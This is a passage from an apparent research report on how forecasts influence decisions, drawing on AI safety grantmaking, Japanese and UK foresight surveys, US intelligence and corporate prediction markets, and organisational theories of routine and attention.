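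People also change their minds for other reasons, including being asked to decide twice. A funder could allow for this by commissioning forecasts for every decision but showing them to staff for only a random half. If 5% of choices changed without a forecast and 15% with one, about 140 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coefficient Giving could make that many decisions in roughly two to five years. Its 2,850 predictions over six years, at three to eight per write-up, imply roughly 350 to 950 write-ups.

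It is harder to tell whether the changed choices were better. Outside reviewers could rate the results without knowing which grants had followed a forecast, but a safety project might take years to produce results. The funder should also record predictions for proposals it rejects and track some that are funded elsewhere. Otherwise it will not learn whether a forecast led it to reject good work.

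No funder appears to have published a record like this. Coefficient Giving's database has the probabilities and outcomes but, as described publicly, not the choices staff would have made without the forecasts. Its 2024 internal survey, which supplied Levin's leverage figures, collected opinions rather than decisions. The contributor from the Social Science Prediction Platform said she knew of no randomised trials on the subject but was working on one.

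Confidentiality makes such records harder to publish, but an outsider could still check them. Someone with no stake in forecasting could examine the institute's confidential cases, as METR examined Anthropic's internal data. They could also interview the officials or executives involved and report how many cases had changed a decision. The report would need to count the cases in which nothing changed, since readers could learn little about what a typical forecast achieves from successes chosen by the institute.

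## Government experience with foresight programmes and forecasting platforms

Governments used foresight to choose which research to support long before anyone funded AI safety. In the 1980s, Irvine and Martin studied foresight for British and Dutch agencies that had to identify promising areas of science. They saw its main purpose as informing research priorities. Experiments were getting more expensive, money was limited, and scientists disagreed about which research deserved funding. Georghiou and Cassingena Harper (2013) similarly write that policymakers wanted foresight to help them set priorities and work out what the users of research needed.

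Japan has the longest record. Since around 1970 it has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years, so people can now compare the early forecasts with what happened.

### How a national exercise works

Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, describes Japan's tenth foresight exercise, which began in 2013 and looked ahead to 2050. Cuhls works at Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute that collaborated on two of the earlier surveys. The organisers first searched databases and published studies for almost certain changes in Japanese society, such as population changes, and held workshops on less certain ones. Committees of experts in eight fields then wrote 932 topics, each describing a specific development. One was technology that automatically finds and fixes minor bugs in large-scale software, which survey respondents expected in about 2024 or 2025.

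In September 2014 the organisers put the topics into an online questionnaire, and 4,309 experts responded. They rated topics on importance, uncertainty, the ethical questions they raised and Japan's competitiveness. They also estimated when the technology would exist and when people would be using it. In the second round they saw the group's answers and could change their own.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since 1992, notes that some respondents adopt the majority view in the second round, so opinions tend to converge. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the expected dates in particular converged, and that the dates for about a fifth of topics moved two or three years later. This convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because some respondents may have learned from the group and others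 may have deferred to it, and their second answers would look the same either way. The organisers therefore also examined the range of opinion before it converged, in case it contained signs of unusual innovations. For a similar reason, distinguished researchers had been invited to write their own scenarios for the eighth foresight.

To turn the answers into advice, staff took the 312 most important topics and picked out those with the highest and lowest scores for uncertainty and discontinuity. They then sorted these by Japan's competitiveness. Cybersecurity, for example, scored high on importance but low on competitiveness. A ministry learns more from that than from a ranking by importance alone, though it still has to decide whether to catch up or buy the technology from abroad.

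Japan has also tried starting from people's needs. After the sixth survey, researchers compared 326 of its topics with seven aspects of daily life, including health, housing and water. Some needs had few matching topics, which meant either that the experts had overlooked a technology or that the solution wasn't technological. An AI safety funder could compare its grants with a list of possible harms in the same way, without forecasting when AI will arrive.

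The UK's Technology Foresight Programme, launched in the 1990s, relied more on discussion. Panels of people from business, universities and government considered different sectors of the economy, aided by a Delphi survey. In 1999 Martin and Ron Johnston drew on foresight in three English-speaking countries and concluded that it could improve a country's capacity to learn and innovate by connecting the people involved. Irvine and Martin had emphasised a different benefit. If the connections are the main benefit, a panel could be worthwhile even if nobody follows its recommendations, but a government might get the same benefit from a few good workshops.

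### What came true and what changed

Later respondents judged that 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% of the topics in the first four Japanese surveys had come about fully or partly. NISTEP puts the figure at about 70% for the first five. It considers the other 30% unlikely to come about even with more time, or likely to turn into something different. Topics in medicine and the environment came about more often than those in transport and energy, and NISTEP links the lower rates in transport and energy to their dependence on large-scale planning. Advances in life science and medicine also tended to arrive sooner than the experts had expected, and NISTEP considers Delphi surveys weak at predicting breakthroughs.

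These percentages are weak evidence of how good the forecasts were. They include partial successes and technologies that arrived years late. The committees also chose developments that experts already considered plausible, and nobody has shown what share of a well-informed journalist's list would have come true. Respondents gave dates rather than probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration as Coefficient Giving checked its staff's.

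Cuhls thinks counting correct predictions is the wrong test of foresight, because foresight is supposed to affect what happens. If the government drops a technology after reading a survey, the prediction counts as a failure even though the survey was useful. A survey can also help a prediction come true. In 1972, for example, Japanese ministries used the Delphi results when they encouraged companies to invest in the fax machine.

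That is a clear case of instrumental use, but it concerns advice to industry. The surveys became more closely connected to public research budgets in 2001, when Japan set up a council, chaired by the prime minister, to write the five-year plans that structure government spending on science. The institute ran the eighth foresight earlier than usual so that the results would be ready for the plan starting in 2006. The results could therefore have influenced the plan, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

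The ninth foresight shows that a survey can match a policy without having influenced it. NISTEP's two main directions for innovation, one in energy and the environment and one in health, correspond to the "green innovation" and "life innovation" of a growth strategy that Japan's cabinet approved in June 2010. But the institute didn't publish the foresight until March 2011. Officials may have seen early results, or the organisers may have arranged their findings under headings that the government already favoured.

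By 2016, policymakers doubted whether they still needed the surveys when so much information was available online. The team that ran the tenth foresight told Cuhls that, according to an evaluation for the council, policymakers didn't know about foresight at all. The surveys had been running for more than 40 years by then. A few officials drafting the national plan could still have used them, but most people choosing research projects probably did not.

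In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007. These experts can describe what they gained and whether they noticed any effect on policy, but most would not have been present when officials set the budget. Yoda also worked for the institute that helped to run the surveys.

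According to the organisers, the surveys make scientists think regularly and in detail about long-term trends, give the government information from people outside it, and let experts reach a consensus in writing without confronting one another. None of these benefits requires accurate forecasts, which may help explain why the programme survived the oil shock of the 1970s. Most other countries abandoned their forecasting activities after failing to foresee the shock, but the Japanese concluded that they needed to update their information more often.

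The European Commission also used expert foresight to help design its research programme for the 2020s, according to Science|Business. That account comes from Nikos Kastrinos, who led the foresight study, and would be more convincing if the officials who wrote the budget confirmed it.

The UK Government Office for Science and the OECD have since used foresight to explore how AI itself might develop by 2030. Any effect on research will be hard to isolate, because funders have had many other reasons to change their plans. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, scans for new risks itself and has dealt with incidents in its own tests. If it funds research on a danger that also appears in a government scenario, the idea may not have come from the scenario. A call for proposals that cites the scenario as its reason would be better evidence of influence.

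### Why US intelligence agencies ignored their own forecasts

US intelligence agencies asked for probabilities of specific events in the near future. These forecasts are easier to evaluate than foresight programmes because each event soon either happens or doesn't. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) investigated why the agencies' efforts had so little effect.

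In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Staff used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. A price of 0.60 for a share that pays 1 implies a 60% chance. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, but one interviewee thought that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

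The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, the agencies' research funder. IARPA's leaders decided that a research funder should not operate a finished system, and funding ran out in 2020. IARPA had also funded a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project won. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts made with the tournament's methods in a finished report.

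Samotin and colleagues took five possible explanations from earlier research and interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022.

| Possible barrier | Meaning | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts gain nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | 60% |
| Lack of interest | Decision-makers don't find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
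| Perceived efficacy | Analysts and officials don't know how accurate the forecasts are | 48% |
| Ease of use | The platforms take too much time or effort | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | People distrust a number when they can't follow the reasoning | 8% |

Some analysts had reason to avoid the market, because it gave junior and senior staff the same say and would have left a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee said he hadn't used forecasting platforms in his work as an analyst because he had assumed the participants were bored people without real jobs. Another said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That objection is reasonable when both figures would lead to the same choice.

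Many interviewees thought that one senior supporter could solve much of the problem. If an official with a budget asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. Samotin and colleagues therefore consider policymakers' lack of interest the most fundamental barrier, although slightly more interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics. Sixty per cent also wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

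Interviewers mainly asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes. The researchers then matched the answers to their five explanations, and counted a match if any one researcher saw a connection. People who are asked for solutions tend to name problems that somebody could solve, so the results may understate barriers that nobody knows how to remove. The interviewees already knew the forecasting projects, and many had links to them. The difference between 60% and 48% is only three people, so the order of the top three barriers is uncertain, but the gap between those three and the other two is much clearer.

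Horowitz also co-wrote *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which draws on 25 interviews too but is more hopeful. Most of the officials said they preferred percentages to words. They had good reason to, because when they were asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers ranged from 50% to 75%. US intelligence guidelines define "likely" as 55–80%, so an official who would act only above 70% can't tell from that word whether to act.

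This preference is compatible with the lack of interest that Samotin and colleagues found, because an official can prefer "60%" to "likely" and still have no decision that depends on the estimate. The white paper also came from supporters of the idea. Its publisher, Perry World House, had backed creating a new government forecasting platform, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

Ciocca and colleagues list 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 12, including the prediction market, had ended by 2022. Research agencies normally fund a project for a few years and expect someone else to adopt the results, so a programme that ended did not necessarily fail. Ciocca and colleagues think some programmes never had a clear intended user, and that others built a working prototype but found no office willing to run it.

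### Was the market more accurate?

If the market's forecasts were no better than ordinary analysis, the agencies lost little by ignoring them. Samotin and colleagues call them more accurate, citing a study that IARPA funded. In that study, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had to compare the market's numbers with reports that mostly expressed uncertainty in words. They turned statements from 41 intelligence reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then worked through the questions, though usually only two or three of them answered any one question. For each question, an analyst:

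- gave a personal forecast before reading the report;
- estimated what probability the report implied;
- adjusted that estimate for events since the report came out;
- gave a new personal forecast.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. The market's newer information doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the readers allowed for recent events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394. The market's advantage was largest on the questions posted soonest after a report, when the market had the least extra information.

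Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found that the readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Their Brier score was 0.194 before they read the reports, against 0.188 for the market. Afterwards it improved to 0.150, better than the market's, though that difference could have been due to chance. The same readers scored worse, at 0.252, when they estimated what the reports implied.

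Mandel, who works for Canada's defence research agency, concluded that these estimates were a poor measure of the reports. The readers had just written down their own forecasts and probably couldn't put them aside when interpreting the reports, as the forecasts and interpretations had a correlation of 0.52. The readers' skill also varied greatly, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended on who happened to read them. He added that people on the market could choose their questions, whereas analysts usually have to answer the ones they are given.

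Stastny and Lehner replied that some correlation was inevitable because both sets of numbers concerned the same events. As a baseline, they compared one reader's personal forecasts with another reader's interpretations, where this bias is impossible. The correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They estimated that bias accounted for about 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They also argued that a phrase such as "fair chance" may not correspond to an exact number, so it is reasonable to judge a report by what its readers understand.

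Their reply answers much of the criticism about bias, but it doesn't explain why an agency would need a market if experienced analysts can do as well on their own. The vague wording may have been the bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. An agency might gain a lot by having an experienced analyst read the report and write down a probability. The agency would need to test this approach with more than five people, but it would cost far less than a market with thousands of users.

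Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events that the market put at around 70% happened, and the reports did about as badly. But the reports contained useful information apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader departed from the forecast that the report implied, and in 32 of those the reader's own forecast was more accurate. A decision-maker who receives only the market's forecast would not see the analysis that made those corrections possible.

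Ciocca and colleagues repeat the better-known claim that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25–30%. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* explains that the two groups made their forecasts under different conditions. The project's forecasters stated probabilities in a survey, while the intelligence staff traded shares in the classified market. Some of the gap in performance could therefore come from how each system collected and combined forecasts, rather than from the forecasters.

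### An insider's view from the UK

The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, wrote in 2026 that forecasters spend weeks refining the wording of a question and much less time finding out what officials need to know. Senior officials often can't say which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools for government also told the director that officials would rather have help finding the right questions than be given a probability.

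Even a useful forecast may not reach the minister. A submission has to pass through senior officials and the minister's private office, and the director expects them to send it back as too technical if it contains a raw percentage. The director had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. The officials in the US interviews liked percentages, but many were analysts or foreign policy specialists, and people who agree to an interview about forecasting may be unusually comfortable with numbers.

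The director sees more value in the discussion that a forecast starts. If two people in a meeting give estimates 40 percentage points apart, they have found a disagreement that words like "likely" would have hidden. They can resolve it before they write the advice and then leave the numbers out. Counting citations, as in the US study, would miss this kind of influence. But the director also counts a forecast as a success if it improves officials' reasoning without changing their final advice, and an outsider would find that improvement almost impossible to check.

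The director has a professional interest in this subject because the Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops for governments and AI organisations. In the essay, which was a prize entry, the director complains that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and reports while people who work directly with officials struggle to get funding. The Bank of England and a team that trains 50,000 British officials were once interested in the workshops, but the director couldn't get funding for them. The director admits that this complaint may sound resentful. The essay's account of clearance comes from direct experience, and nothing in the US interviews contradicts it. The claim that workshops would do more good than platforms needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of decisions by teams that had the training and teams still waiting for it.

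The essay also reports that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market. The director may mean Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform that Ciocca and colleagues suggested in 2022 as a possible model for the US. If so, the most promising example in their paper has since closed.

### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety funders have fewer layers between the forecast and the decision than governments do. A programme officer at a foundation can read a forecast and change a grant recommendation the same day, with no private office to remove the numbers first. Some of the people who advise on grants, such as Levin, also build timeline models. Lack of interest in probabilities and ignorance of forecasters' track records should therefore be smaller obstacles for these funders than they were in the intelligence agencies.

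People who are comfortable with probabilities don't always use them to make decisions. The Swift Centre's director has found that even organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, rarely let it affect their own decisions. A commenter on the director's essay offered a counterexample, an animal welfare fund that forecasts the outcomes of its grants. Coefficient Giving also forecasts the outcomes of its grants, though its records don't show whether the predictions change what it funds.

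One US interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." That problem could easily recur at Coefficient Giving, where other funds have made the forecasting grants since the Forecasting Fund closed. The people who choose AI safety grants could now commission the forecasts they need, or each could assume that a colleague will do it.

AI safety is a small field, so it would also struggle to copy Japan's surveys. Japan's tenth foresight had more than 4,000 respondents, while the 2025 survey of AI safety research areas had 53, many of whom probably depended on the same few funders. Japan could spend two years on an exercise that would inform a five-year plan, but the AI Futures Project's August forecasts were out of date by November. A safety funder could borrow the parts that take less time, such as listing needs before research topics and recording opinions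 before the group converges.

Much of AI safety also depends on governments, which run their own institutes, fund academics and decide what companies must test. A forecast that gives an event a 35% probability may persuade a foundation, but forecasters may have to present it to a minister as a paragraph without numbers. Forecasters who want to influence public research funding would therefore need to explain their reasoning and find out beforehand which decision the official has to make.

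## How limited attention and organisational routine affect the use of forecasts

Finding out which decision an official has to make helps only if the official is willing to reopen it. Most organisations leave most past choices alone because nobody has time to reconsider them all. Researchers have studied this since the 1950s, mainly in companies, and their theories differ on what would get a research organisation to act on a new forecast.

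### Settling for good enough

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed that people set an "aspiration level", the least they will accept, then examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it. Someone selling a house takes the first offer above her price, and a chess player who finds a forced mate stops looking. Economists had assumed that a rational person compares every option and picks the best, but Simon argued that there was no evidence that people make such calculations, or could make them, when a choice is at all complex. He tried his kind of search on two chess positions, where 16 moves could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

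The funder in the earlier example expected a value of 5.2 from agenda B, the long theory programme. Suppose it regards anything above 4 as acceptable. If news about agenda A, the quick tests and safeguards, raised A's expected value from 4.2 to 7, the funder would stay with B without looking at A, because B would still be good enough. But if a forecaster who is right 80% of the time reported that AI would arrive early, B's expected value would fall to 2.9 and the funder would start looking for alternatives. Simon's theory therefore predicts that forecasts change an organisation's choices much more often when they make its current work look inadequate than when they make something else look better.

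The funder could also lower its standards. Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when people easily find acceptable options and fall when they struggle to. More persistent people look for new options before they settle for less. A funder that hears "early" and has no other agenda in mind might therefore decide that 2.9 is the most anyone can expect on short timelines.

Simon also gave students and friends a problem in which the result depended heavily on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were very reluctant to choose between the options he allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. An AI safety funder who did the same would look for a robust choice like agenda C. But Simon mentioned this only in a footnote, didn't say how many people he asked, and described his evidence in general as casual observation.

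### Waiting for a problem

Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that organisations look for new approaches mainly when their results fall short of a target. A new forecast doesn't lower an organisation's results, so if forecasters shorten their AI timelines by two years, an interpretability team will still have published as many papers as before, and its managers will see no problem to solve.

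This theory predicts that failures will shift more resources than forecasts do, as they did after the incidents in the summer of 2026. The theory fits Anthropic's earlier security drive less well, although the company was partly responding to problems it could already see.

Some members of an organisation look for solutions close to what they already do, while others look further afield. *An experimental study of micro-level heterogeneity in problemistic search* argues that poor results shift the balance towards the more distant search, and tests the idea in a laboratory with a repetitive task and regular feedback. If this also holds for research funders, a funder that has had a bad year will be more open to an unfamiliar agenda than one that has had a good year, even if both have read the same forecast. However, funders get feedback much more slowly than people in a laboratory, and may not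 know for years whether a year's results were poor.

A forecaster could apply Cyert and March's theory by presenting a forecast as a missed target. For example, "your project will finish two years too late" gives a manager a problem to fix, which "AI will probably automate AI research by 2028" does not. This only works if the organisation has said when it needs the results, as Anthropic did in its Roadmap.

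### Routines and the cost of the unfamiliar

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter based their 1982 theory of how companies behave on routines. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, build on that work and use "routine" broadly, to include forms, rules, procedures and shared beliefs. According to Levitt and March, staff match a procedure to the situation more than they calculate which action would have the best consequences. The procedures reflect what people think happened in the past more than what they expect in the future, and can remain in use even if most of the staff leave.

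An organisation that relies on routine will probably handle a forecast like any other report. Someone will summarise and circulate it, and the next grant round will open on the usual date with the usual budget and criteria. Even if a new director believes the forecast, little may change, because the forms, reviewers and calendar will be the same.

Practice makes this worse. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that labour costs fell steadily as a factory built more aircraft:

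cost of the *n*th aircraft = cost of the first × *n*^(−a)

Suppose that grants follow the same pattern, with *a* equal to 0.32, so that each doubling of experience reduces the effort by a fifth. A foundation that has made 64 grants for testing models would need about a quarter as much effort for the next one as for the first. If a new forecast leads it to fund theory, where it has no experience, its first theory grant could take almost four times as much effort as another testing grant. The foundation might conclude that theory is a poor investment, when the extra effort is due to its lack of practice at funding it.

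Levitt and March call this a competency trap. They think an organisation is more likely to escape if the alternative is much better, or if its staff learn the new routine quickly. A forecast that slightly favours another agenda is therefore unlikely to be enough to make an organisation switch.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from success. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so people credit whatever they happened to be doing. A funder in a fast-growing field will see its grantees hire more people and publish more papers almost regardless of which agenda it picked. When results are bad, supporters of a policy tend to conclude that nobody pursued it hard enough, while opponents conclude that it was wrong. People also overestimate the probability of events that happened recently, so an organisation that learns mainly from incidents may prepare too much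 for a repeat of the last one.

### Information as a sign of competence

Managers may spend a lot of time and effort gathering information and then ignore it when they make decisions, according to Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses a paper by Martha Feldman and James March. The information still makes them look competent, and the more they have, the more competent they look. A research organisation that behaved this way would commission a forecast, quote it in its strategy and carry on as before. This is close to the symbolic use described earlier, except that the organisation may not yet have a decision to justify.

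The forecasts an organisation pays for can help show whether it uses them to make decisions or mainly to look careful. If it mainly wants to look careful, any forecast from a respected source will do, as long as other people hear about it. If it wants help with a decision, it needs a forecast on its own question and may prefer to keep the answer private. The Forecasting Research Institute's confidential work for AI companies is therefore slightly better evidence of real use than citations in public reports, but only slightly, because company staff may also want to impress their own managers.

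Information can also go unused for more innocent reasons. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* presents a formal model of organisations whose members disagree about goals. Leaders who already have enough support for a change make it without gathering information first. Leaders who lack support gather information in the hope of persuading the others, but they often fail, so the organisation learns a lot without changing.

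In AI safety, the model predicts that a foundation with a divided board will commission more forecasts than an AI company whose leaders agree, and that many of those forecasts will not change any decisions. The share of commissioned forecasts that change decisions would then be low partly because of who commissions them. This makes it weaker evidence of what forecasts could do for an organisation that is ready to change.

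### How people respond to advice and numbers

Someone who reads a forecast usually has an opinion already. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then makes a final estimate. Researchers measure how far the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked students for the dates of historical events and found that they gave an adviser's estimate a weight of roughly 30% when revising their own. A weight of 50%, which is a simple average of the two estimates, would usually have made their answers more accurate.

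In the A and B example, this habit could cancel the value of a good forecast. A report of "early" should move the funder's probability from 0.40 to 0.73, and the funder has to move at least 31% of the way to pass 0.50 and switch to A. A funder that moved only 30% of the way would stop just short of 0.50 and stay with B, even though it had taken the forecast seriously by the standards of these experiments.

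Caution can be justified. The figure of 0.73 depends on the funder knowing that the forecaster is right 80% of the time, but nobody has a track record like that for the arrival of transformative AI. Students guessing dates also have less at stake and less expertise than a foundation. Experts vary too. The analysts in the US intelligence study improved their forecasts by reading a report, but few people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds.

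The way a forecast is expressed can affect how people use it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. A funder might react similarly to "a 35% chance by 2028" and commission another study instead of reallocating money. That would be sensible if the study could be finished in time to change the decision.

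*Coping with Uncertainty* finds that people deal with incomplete information mainly by making an assumption and reasoning from it. An organisation that receives a forecast distribution running from 2027 to 2045 may therefore write "assume 2032" in its plan and lose the rest of the information in the distribution. Google DeepMind's plan reduces this problem by stating its assumptions openly.

None of these studies compares how a probability and a scenario affect people choosing research. An experiment could give grantmakers the same set of proposals along with a number, a range or a scenario like *AI 2027*, and compare how they divide the money. No such experiment on AI safety grants appears to exist.

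### Grant rounds and the speed of forecasts

When a forecast favours unfamiliar research, proposals for that research still have to pass review. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert reviewers at a leading university, producing 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. A foundation that responds to a forecast by inviting new kinds of work could therefore reject some of those proposals at review, even if no one decided to reject the forecast.

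Political scientists have long argued that last year's budget is the best guide to this year's. AI safety funders haven't published yearly budgets by research area that would let outsiders check how closely this holds for them. No one seems to have repeated the novelty experiment with AI safety proposals either.

Forecasts can be updated more than once during a single funding call or doctorate. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, or about every three and a half months. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks was open for about eight months, long enough at that rate for two updates before all the grants had been made. A student who takes five years over a doctorate would see about 17 updates.

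If a foundation makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year, it can redirect at most a third of its budget in any year without cutting existing grants. Moving all its funding from one research area to another would take three years. If an organisation accepted the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the forecast was right, it would still be partway through the change when that system was built. But an organisation that changed direction every time a forecast was updated would struggle to finish any project.

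### When it is right to stay put

Agendas A and B cost nothing to swap in the original example. A real organisation that has spent years on B has hired theorists, promised them funding and built up half-finished work. After a report of "early", A is worth 5.18 and B 2.91, so an organisation already working on B gains by switching only if the switch costs less than about 2.27:

value of the forecast = 0.44 × (2.27 − switching cost)

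The 0.44 is the probability that the forecaster says "early". With no switching cost, the forecast is worth 1.0, as before. Its value falls to 0.56 with a cost of 1, 0.12 with a cost of 2, and zero with a cost above 2.27.

The switching cost also creates a range of probabilities in which an organisation shouldn't switch, though an outsider could easily mistake this for stubbornness. When the probability of early arrival is *p*, the expected value of A minus that of B is 10*p* − 5. If the switching cost is 1, an organisation on B should wait until *p* is above 0.6, while one on A should wait until *p* is below 0.4. Between those figures, two organisations with the same beliefs and goals should do different things if one started on A and the other on B.

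Ordinary distrust of advice makes switching even less likely. To reach 0.6, the organisation would have to move 61% of the way towards the forecaster's view, about twice as far as the students in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study typically moved. A moderate switching cost and ordinary distrust of advice can therefore stop a good forecast from changing anything, even if neither would seem unreasonable to the people involved.

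A second argument for routine is that careful calculation can do worse than a simple rule if the inputs are poor. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing investments with a rule that divides the money equally. None of the methods consistently did better across seven datasets. The paper estimated that a standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split for 25 assets, because with less data, errors in estimating returns outweigh the gains from optimising.

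AI safety funders have far worse data than investors. Levin's weights for four periods of AI development depended on a guessed multiplier, and a milder guess gave quite different weights. The table shows what a funder would lose by dividing its money equally between the four periods, using Levin's weights, or averaging his weights with those from the milder guess. Losses are a percentage of the gain from doubling the whole budget, again assuming that each doubling of spending on a period brings the same gain.

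| If the correct weights are | Equal split loses | Levin's weights lose | Average of the two loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's (44%, 24%, 19%, 13%) | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| The milder set (24%, 27%, 21%, 28%) | 1% | 18% | 4% |

A funder who can't tell which set of estimates is right does about as well with an equal split as with Levin's weights, and an equal split doesn't need a model. Averaging the two sets of estimates does better than either. The table therefore supports using simple rules more than ignoring forecasts. An equal split also depends on how the funder divides the future into periods. If the funder counted 2027 and 2028 separately, work aimed at AI before 2029 would get two fifths of the money instead of a quarter.

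Simple routines, such as splitting money equally between scenarios, make sense when forecasts are weak or contradictory, but the case for them weakens as forecasts improve. If there are only two scenarios and the early one should get 60% of the money, an equal split loses about 3% of the gain from doubling the budget. The funder does better using its own estimate only if that estimate is between 50% and about 69%. If the early scenario should get 80%, the equal split loses 28% of that gain.

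### Why companies abandoned prediction markets

Companies have tried to make better forecasts part of their routine by running prediction markets, in which employees bet on internal questions. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than 25 companies that have used these markets, including Microsoft, Ford and Siemens, and reports that most used them only for a short time. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with academics did, even though the market had predicted printer sales better than the company's own methods.

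Poor accuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason organisations make little use of forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Yagudin and colleagues quote their finding that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of experts. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested it could be on time.

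The most detailed account is *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, in which Schwarz describes the company's two markets, the second of which he built. The first, Prophit, opened in 2005, and about 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years. Its markets covered over 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. But the team mainly wanted to launch Prophit to the public, and most online gambling was illegal. Regulators lost interest in making an exception after the 2008 financial crisis. The team then struggled to get engineers, its members left, and the market closed in 2011. One of its founders later regretted treating the internal version as a stepping stone instead of a product in its own right.

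Prophit did influence at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and the market gave it a very low chance of doing so on time. A senior executive joked to the whole company about the lack of "brown-nosing". The leadership then made some hard decisions and completed the hire. This fits Cyert and March's theory, since Google had a target and had been missing it. The forecast made the failure public and harder to ignore. But Schwarz got the story from a founder of the market, and nobody can say whether Google would have hired someone that quarter anyway.

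Schwarz started the second market, Gleangen, in 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 people had used it, but he found it hard to get managers to act on its forecasts. He offered it to the teams that predict how many computers and how much power Google's data centres will need. An error in those predictions could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust the forecasts and connect them to other systems. Their process also determined which parts of Google got scarce resources, and a market could have disrupted that.

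Secrecy was another obstacle. When Schwarz worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company, he showed a vice-president a market's forecasts of safety measures. The vice-president objected that they would help divisions share information that his own division wanted to restrict. AI companies and government institutes have similar reasons to limit who knows about a model's dangerous abilities, so a market on those abilities might have very few participants who know enough to be useful.

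Some practitioners think internal prediction markets fail because the idea is flawed. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, mwstory argues that players want clear questions on which they can compete fairly, whereas managers want to know how worried they should be and what to do. Questions that suit the players often cover things the managers care less about. A market also can't identify a risk that nobody has thought to ask about. mwstory puts the usual cost at six figures or more, and is sceptical of explanations that blame bureaucracy or ignorance, since many of the leaders who ask about markets are enthusiastic. The essay ends by promoting the Swift Centre's alternative, written briefings from skilled forecasters, so mwstory has a stake in the argument.

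Most AI safety organisations are also too small for a prediction market. Google's 15,000 users were about 8% of its staff, and roughly 1,000 of them traded in a given month. At the same rates, an organisation with 200 employees would have 16 users and about one trader a month. It could recruit more by paying people or asking them directly, but it would then have little need for a market to combine their answers.

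Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that companies drop prediction markets than about why. They also suggested that companies might drop them because the benefit is too small to notice. A market that made a company's decisions 20% better could be well worth its cost, yet managers might not see the improvement during a trial and would cancel the market. Yagudin and colleagues advised their client, a lending company, not to set one up.

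### Making forecasts part of the routine

If organisations act mainly when they miss a target, they can set a trigger in advance to serve as that target. OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability led it to tighten security, but the company did not direct the freed computing power mainly to safety. A trigger for moving research money would therefore need to specify where the money goes as well as when it moves.

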